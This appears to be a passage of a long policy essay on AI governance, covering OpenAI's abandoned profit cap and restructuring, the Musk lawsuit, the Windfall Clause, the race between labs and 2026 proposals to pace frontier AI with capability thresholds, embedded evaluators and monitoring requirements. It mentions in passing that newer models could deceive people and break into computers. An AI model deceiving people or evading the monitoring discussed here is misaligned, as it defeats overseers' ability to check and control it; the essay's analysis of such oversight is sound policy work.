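The break-even values are about $405 billion, $1.35 trillion and $6.8 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit does better with the fixed share if OpenAI is worth less than $1.35 trillion, but gives up $6.4 trillion if the company is worth $10 trillion. To make up that difference, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's holding from 26% to 90%.

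Nobody knows V in advance, and this uncertainty makes the cap worth more to the nonprofit relative to the 26% stake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI will pay out $100 billion and a 10% chance that it will pay out $4.1 trillion, which averages $500 billion. The stake is then worth $130 billion on average. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit receives nothing under the cap in the likely case and $3.1 trillion in the unlikely one, an average of $310 billion. A nonprofit that holds the right to the excess should therefore want a high price for it even when the company's current value is well below C.

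OpenAI would object that the cap lowers V, because a company that cannot attract investors will build less. This objection is strong when the company's value is near the break-even point. If C is $1 trillion and the company would be worth $1.4 trillion without a cap, the nonprofit would no longer do better with the cap if it made the company just 3% less valuable. But if the company would be worth $10 trillion without a cap, the nonprofit would do better with one unless it destroyed almost two-thirds of that value.

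The reported yearly increases would also help OpenAI's case. Ten increases would raise C from $1 trillion to $6.2 trillion, and the break-even value to $8.4 trillion. If the contracts included them, the nonprofit had already lost much of the excess before it exchanged its claim for shares. Each new funding round now reduces the Foundation's percentage, whereas under the cap it would have added another group of investors to be paid first.

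### The case for the change and the case against it

OpenAI argued that it could not keep up with richer rivals under the old structure. Its lawyers noted that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for his AI company, xAI, and that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion in 2025. If OpenAI fell behind, they wrote, companies with no charitable mission might control AGI. They also thought that employees and investors wanted shares they could easily understand.

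Altman gave a different reason in May 2025, in a letter to employees that Obsolete quotes. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did. He was rejecting the expectation behind the early proposals. With many strong competitors, OpenAI is less likely to make profits beyond the cap, so the public loses less if the cap is removed, but investors also lose less if it stays. OpenAI found the cap hard to keep because investors could take their money to a rival without one, but that doesn't justify letting OpenAI's owners keep everything if the company turns out to dominate after all.

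In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and law professors published the Not For Private Gain letter, which asked the two attorneys general to stop the original plan. They argued that no sum of money could compensate the nonprofit for losing control over AGI, and counted the cap on investors' profits among the protections the public would lose. OpenAI reversed its plan the following month, which at least formally met their main demand, but did not bring back the cap.

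A separate petition that month, from nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, accused OpenAI of failing to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers answered that those assets were mainly the nonprofit's capped stake and its right to the excess, and that nobody had diverted them. By their own account, the right to the excess was one of the charity's most valuable assets, and the charity traded it away five months later. Independent financial advisers advised the charity's board, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the transaction. The price may have been fair, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing C.

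Other critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. People interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) saw many ways the company could end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board dismissed Altman in 2023, which is a partial counterexample, but his return within five days supports Weissman's broader point.

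In one respect, the cap gave the nonprofit a worse incentive than the Foundation's $130 billion in shares, which some fear will lead it to put the share price before safety. Under the cap, the nonprofit would profit from the excess only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Suppose OpenAI could choose between a certain value of $900 billion and a 10% chance of $9 trillion, with C at $1 trillion. The excess is worth nothing in the first case and $800 billion on average in the second. A 26% stake is worth $234 billion on average in both cases, so it gives the Foundation no financial reason to gamble.

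### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. Press accounts of the damages he sought range from $79 billion (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*, 2026) to $150 billion (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*).

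On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the jury had to decide whether any harm occurred before cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. Musk testified that suspecting a theft is different from knowing that one has happened.

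The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. As Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains, jurors were to skip that question on the verdict form once they found that a claim was filed too late. OpenAI kept its new structure without a ruling that it was entitled to adopt it.

Musk promised to appeal, and asked the judge to enter a final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. By the autumn of 2026 she had not entered one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The lawsuit still contained antitrust claims about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. The judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and she had appointed a mediator. Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) gives 15 March 2027 as the trial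 date.

### Towards a public listing

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that the company was then valued at $852 billion and still losing money. He linked the filing to the restructuring that had prepared the way for it. A cap negotiated separately with each investor would have been very awkward to apply to shares that are traded every day.

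OpenAI then delayed the listing. In November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to fund its charitable work. To raise the $25 billion it promised, it would have to sell about a fifth of its original holding at the October 2025 price, but only about 7% if the company were valued at $1.4 trillion and new shares had not reduced the Foundation's percentage. It could still appoint the company's directors as long as it kept its Class N stock, but every ordinary share it sold would reduce what it received from any later windfall.

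## Why the proposals lost ground and what took their place

By late 2026 the common good principle survived mainly in mission statements, OpenAI seldom mentioned its pledge to assist a rival, no AI company was known to have signed the Windfall Clause, and OpenAI had abolished its profit cap. Companies seldom publish their motives, so the reasons have to be inferred from what they did. There are four plausible explanations, and none of them fits every case:

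| Explanation | Common good principle | Assist pledge | Windfall Clause | Profit cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single leader emerged | Partly | Well | Hardly | Partly |
| More money was at stake | Partly | Partly | Only in recent years | Well |
| Companies interpreted their own promises | Well | Well | No | Partly |
| Attention moved to rules for several developers | Hardly | Well | Partly | No |

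### How often the lead has changed

The best evidence on competition is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

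These figures count models rather than companies. If OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, that counts as a change of lead even though OpenAI is still ahead. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and that this was Anthropic's first lead since its Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. So Anthropic was behind for most of the period, and one of its rivals may have led for much longer than seven weeks at a stretch.

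Even so, the gaps between companies have been short. Amodei says that American labs are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese labs by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

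### What close competition explains

Close competition plausibly explains why OpenAI never acted on the assist pledge. OpenAI would have had to give up its own work for one particular rival, and no rival stayed ahead long enough to be an obvious choice. But close competition doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped repeating the pledge. It could have kept doing so while it waited, without giving up any of its work, and a close race was the situation that worried it in 2018.

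The common good principle also lost some of its urgency, because several strong developers can check one another, while nobody could check a single dominant one. But competition does not explain why OpenAI stopped telling the tax authority that it would spread the benefits of AI as evenly as possible, since several rich companies can exclude the public from those benefits as easily as one can. Competition affected the profit cap mainly because investors could take their money to a lab without one.

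Competition hardly explains why the Windfall Clause stalled. The Clause needs only a few very profitable firms to work, and Nvidia became profitable enough to owe money under it while its customers were still competing for the lead. If competition keeps the labs' own profits below the threshold, they would owe nothing, which should make them more willing to sign. A lab might still refuse because investors could prefer a rival that had not signed, but it would have that worry whether its closest rival was two months or two years behind.

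### A lead could open up again

Epoch's figures cover a period when people did most of the research. Bostrom argues that a lead of a few months can become decisive if the last stretch of progress is fast enough, and in 2026 the heads of the leading labs began to say that AI was speeding up their work.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help was much of the reason.

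Faster research can widen a gap in ability even if the gap in time stays the same. Suppose one lab is two months ahead of another. At last year's speed, that lead is worth two months of last year's progress. If both labs work twice as fast, it is worth four months of last year's progress, and if both work ten times as fast, it is worth twenty. During those two months, the runner-up faces a far more capable rival. If the leader's AI speeds up research first, the gap in time will grow as well.

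OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when, after an upgrade, one of them began to answer long-standing questions in quick succession. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI research might see a similar rush of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

There are reasons to doubt that one lab would pull far ahead. Pachocki expects many of the advances to be simple ideas that people have overlooked, which are easy to copy once they leak. Competitors also have capable researchers of their own, both human and AI. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. But the short leads of 2024 to 2026 are weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research. Early writers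 may be right about that period even if they were wrong about the years before it.

### What the money explains

The growing sums at stake explain the end of the profit cap best, since investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure. They also explain part of the change in OpenAI's mission statement. In 2016 OpenAI could easily say it didn't need a financial return, but that claim became awkward once it had investors who expected one.

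Financial incentives explain less about the assist pledge. It would cost OpenAI far more to stop competing now than in 2018, so its directors have a stronger reason to interpret the pledge narrowly. But the pledge's conditions were never clearly met, so nobody had to choose between keeping it and making money.

The explanation fits the Windfall Clause only in recent years. Signing could now cost the shareholders of a leading lab tens of billions of dollars, but in 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of pledging a remote windfall at less than $1 billion, and for most firms it would have been far lower. No firm is known to have signed then either, perhaps because no company was under pressure to sign and nobody had written a contract that lawyers were confident a court would enforce. By the time AI profits were large enough for outsiders to care, the companies most likely to have to pay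 had much more to lose by signing.

Companies with large sums at stake have still made smaller sacrifices. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later Amodei announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and the share price rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but it shows that a newly listed company could announce one without a sell-off. A six-week delay is also a far smaller sacrifice than leaving the race or giving away half of all profits above a threshold.

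### Promises that companies interpret for themselves

OpenAI alone decided whether its assist pledge applied and what it required. It could therefore replace a promise to help a whole project with a looser plan to work together on safety problems, without announcing that it had withdrawn anything. This discretion explains what happened to the pledge at least as well as competition does, because it accounts for the changes in wording as well as the lack of action.

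It also explains how the common good principle, which had no outside judge either, could lose much of its meaning while remaining popular.

OpenAI's investors had contracts, so the company could not simply announce a new meaning of "100 times" in its profit cap. But it negotiated the later caps in private, and its nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the cap on terms that outsiders cannot fully check. Two attorneys general reviewed that exchange, so it received much more outside scrutiny than the assist pledge did.

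The explanation does not hold for the Windfall Clause, because O'Keefe and colleagues replaced the company's judgment with a formula and gave an outside body the right to sue. These terms may even have made the Clause harder to adopt, since a company that might sign a vague statement about sharing would hesitate much more over one that a court can enforce.

### The turn to rules for several developers

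Between 2021 and 2023, officials and researchers increasingly discussed rules that would apply to every developer of powerful AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and in November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. In the 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and having developers pause together when a model failed.

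The turn to common rules is consistent with the assist pledge, because such rules address the same danger of a careless race without asking anyone to drop out. OpenAI took part in this turn. But it may partly result from the other changes. Once several labs were close together, a rule that bound only the runner-up looked like a poor way to make the race safer. People had also stopped trusting the labs to judge themselves, which gave them good reason to want inspectors.

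The shift to safety rules explains only part of what happened to the Windfall Clause. Safety tests don't share profits, so they could not replace the Clause, but safety rules may have taken up the time of people who would otherwise have campaigned for it. Those who still wanted to share the gains from AI could turn to governments. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed tax policy among five areas that AI would force governments to rethink, and Anthropic published proposals on job losses alongside the essay.

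OpenAI removed its profit cap to raise money. The shift to common rules does not explain the removal, because regulators had not offered the public another claim on OpenAI's excess profits.

### From a yearly limit to common thresholds

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, described the new approach three years before it became popular. It called for coordination among the leading developers. One option was a collective agreement to limit how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, backed by a new organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

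The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find projects to inspect. Under the proposal, companies could start by following parts of such a regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce it. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could carry on without licences or audits.

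OpenAI's leaders did not propose stopping the development of superintelligence altogether. They argued that because so many people were trying to build it and the cost was falling, stopping them would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

The idea gained much more support in the summer of 2026. Employees of several leading labs signed an open letter asking for the means to pace AI development, and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei, who had signed, set out his own plan in September. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with almost the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators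 without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei had a reasonable explanation for why this was a good idea in 2026 and not in 2023. He thought the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Newer models could deceive people and break into computers, so researchers would have something useful to study in an extra year or two.

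Altman publicly agreed that the field needed to slow down, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also asked for limits on how fast AI could improve itself and on how far developers could get ahead of their safety work. One possible rule would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic had already begun a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

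In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that many companies should be able to succeed, and rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". It proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, even if the AI does exactly what its makers intend, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether they could still monitor what their models were doing.

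### What a shared duty changes

The assist pledge would require only the lab that was behind to give anything up, and that lab would have to trust the winner. A common limit slows every lab somewhat but lets each keep its place in the market. Labs don't have to decide whether a rival's values are good enough, though they do need to know whether the others have slowed down.

Suppose lab A reaches a threshold on 1 January and lab B on 1 April. Each is meant to spend six months improving its safeguards before going further. If both comply, A moves on in July and B in October, so A keeps its three-month lead. If B skips the work, it moves on in April, three months ahead of A. If A expects this, it will be tempted to skip the work too.

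A fixed waiting period preserves the order of the labs, but a ceiling may let a trailing lab catch up. If no lab may pass the threshold until researchers have found a good way to monitor models beyond it, and A finds one in July and shares it, both labs can move on then. B will have caught up because A had to wait. A leader therefore has more to lose from a ceiling than from a waiting period, and may be reluctant to share the safety research that would allow every lab to proceed.

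Ceilings could also leave the labs closer in capability when they resume development. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if everyone knows how capable the others are, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none if the lead disappears. After a ceiling rises, rules would therefore have to provide nearly all the safety. This is a good reason to keep the thresholds close together, so that labs cannot race far before the next check.

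### Finding a common measure

Labs can't agree to stop at a threshold until they agree on how to measure capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

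log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower number means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. The Free Press Journal lists what OpenAI observed at several levels:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
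|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects more abilities to appear in the last range, but admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree not to pass certain levels until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

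Perplexity is appealing because it gives a single number early in a model's development, before the model becomes a product. But it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can make the same model much more capable afterwards by training it to reason. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

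In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading labs, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that a year's improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to those labs. With pretraining capped, they would probably put more money and talent into the other methods, and progress might slow by less.

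Labs also cut text into tokens differently and test on different material. Microsoft's AI chief said the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI calculated its figures with its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. An independent body could solve much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character instead of per token. It would still need other tests for what models learn after pretraining, and OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

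### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Inspectors who tracked only computing power and energy would miss part of a lab's progress, because labs also find more efficient methods that get better results from the same computers. Embedded evaluators might notice these improvements, because they can look at how a company trains its models and talk to the people who train them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

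Labs have already found this promise hard to keep in full. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but writes that neither has given them access as broad as an employee's, because the labs want to protect their trade secrets. The worry is understandable, since the same evaluators may work with several competitors, but a lab could use it as an excuse to keep them away from the work that most needs checking. A regulator could reduce the problem by employing the evaluators itself and penalising them for leaks.

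The blogger also doubts that mandatory risk reports would do much by themselves, because a company could meet every formal requirement while revealing very little. Amodei proposes giving authorities the power to block a model, so a company that filed a bad report could be stopped from releasing it. In its November post, OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the common limits and what part governments would play, and conceded that applying the standards would always involve some judgment. If each lab makes that judgment about its own models, common limits will have the same weakness as the assist pledge.

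The companies have not yet agreed to give up much. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, and companies can easily support a limit that nobody has specified. OpenAI and Anthropic did make some real sacrifices on their own when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and Anthropic delayed its next one. But each company chose the length of its own delay, the sort of decision a common standard is supposed to make for them.

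### Who would lose from common limits

Critics worry that tighter regulation would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the industry's standards, Asianet Newsable reports. A lab with thousands of employees can afford evaluators and lengthy audits more easily than a new one can. The exemption for weaker models that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would protect most small companies, but not a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders. The public might accept reduced competition if the limits worked as intended, but limits that did little for safety would mainly protect the established companies.

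Others think slowing down is far too weak a response. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November essay by calling for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. A ban is easier to state in law than a series of thresholds, although officials would still need a way to tell which systems were too powerful. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first.

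That concern also limits his own plan. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but Chinese models have been only seven months behind on average. If American labs added a year to their schedules and Chinese labs didn't slow down, the Chinese labs would probably overtake them. Amodei wants to prevent this with export controls on chips and better protection against theft. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American labs would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work, but it becomes less so as they approach the frontier. The delay Anthropic announced was six weeks, about a fifth of the average gap.

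American companies that agreed on a pace among themselves would also face the competition-law problem that Hua and Belfield described for the assist pledge. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law imposing the same limit on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

### One public project

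A few proposals keep the older idea that one project should lead, but give the lead to a public body. In 2023 OpenAI mentioned, as the alternative to a yearly limit, a project that major governments could set up and many existing efforts would join. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so.

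Researchers in a single project would have no competitor to beat, so they could spend as long as they needed on safety. No private company would have to judge whether a rival deserved its help. The member states would own the results and could divide the profits without needing anyone to sign a Windfall Clause. Such a project would be close to the formal worldwide collaboration that Bostrom hoped for in 2014.

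But governments would have to inspect the rest of the world at least as thoroughly as they would under common limits, because a company that secretly kept working after everyone else had stopped might have no competitors outside the project. If five labs shared a limit and one secretly exceeded it, that lab would gain an advantage, but the other four would be close behind. The project would also need very good security, because a spy who stole its work would get the best of what every country had contributed.

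Deciding who would control a public project is even harder. If the largest contributors had the most votes, most of humanity would have little say over the world's most powerful technology. If every country had one vote, the United States and China would probably not hand over their best researchers and computers. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. A public project would need an outside check unless its members could reliably stop one another from misusing it.

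OpenAI seems to have moved away from the idea. Its statement *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals, and in a November 2026 post OpenAI asks developers to keep competing while they work on common standards. The AI Futures Project also wants countries to coordinate the pace of development. It suggests the United States begin with rules for its own companies and later try to extend them to other countries. This requires much less initial agreement than founding a joint laboratory.
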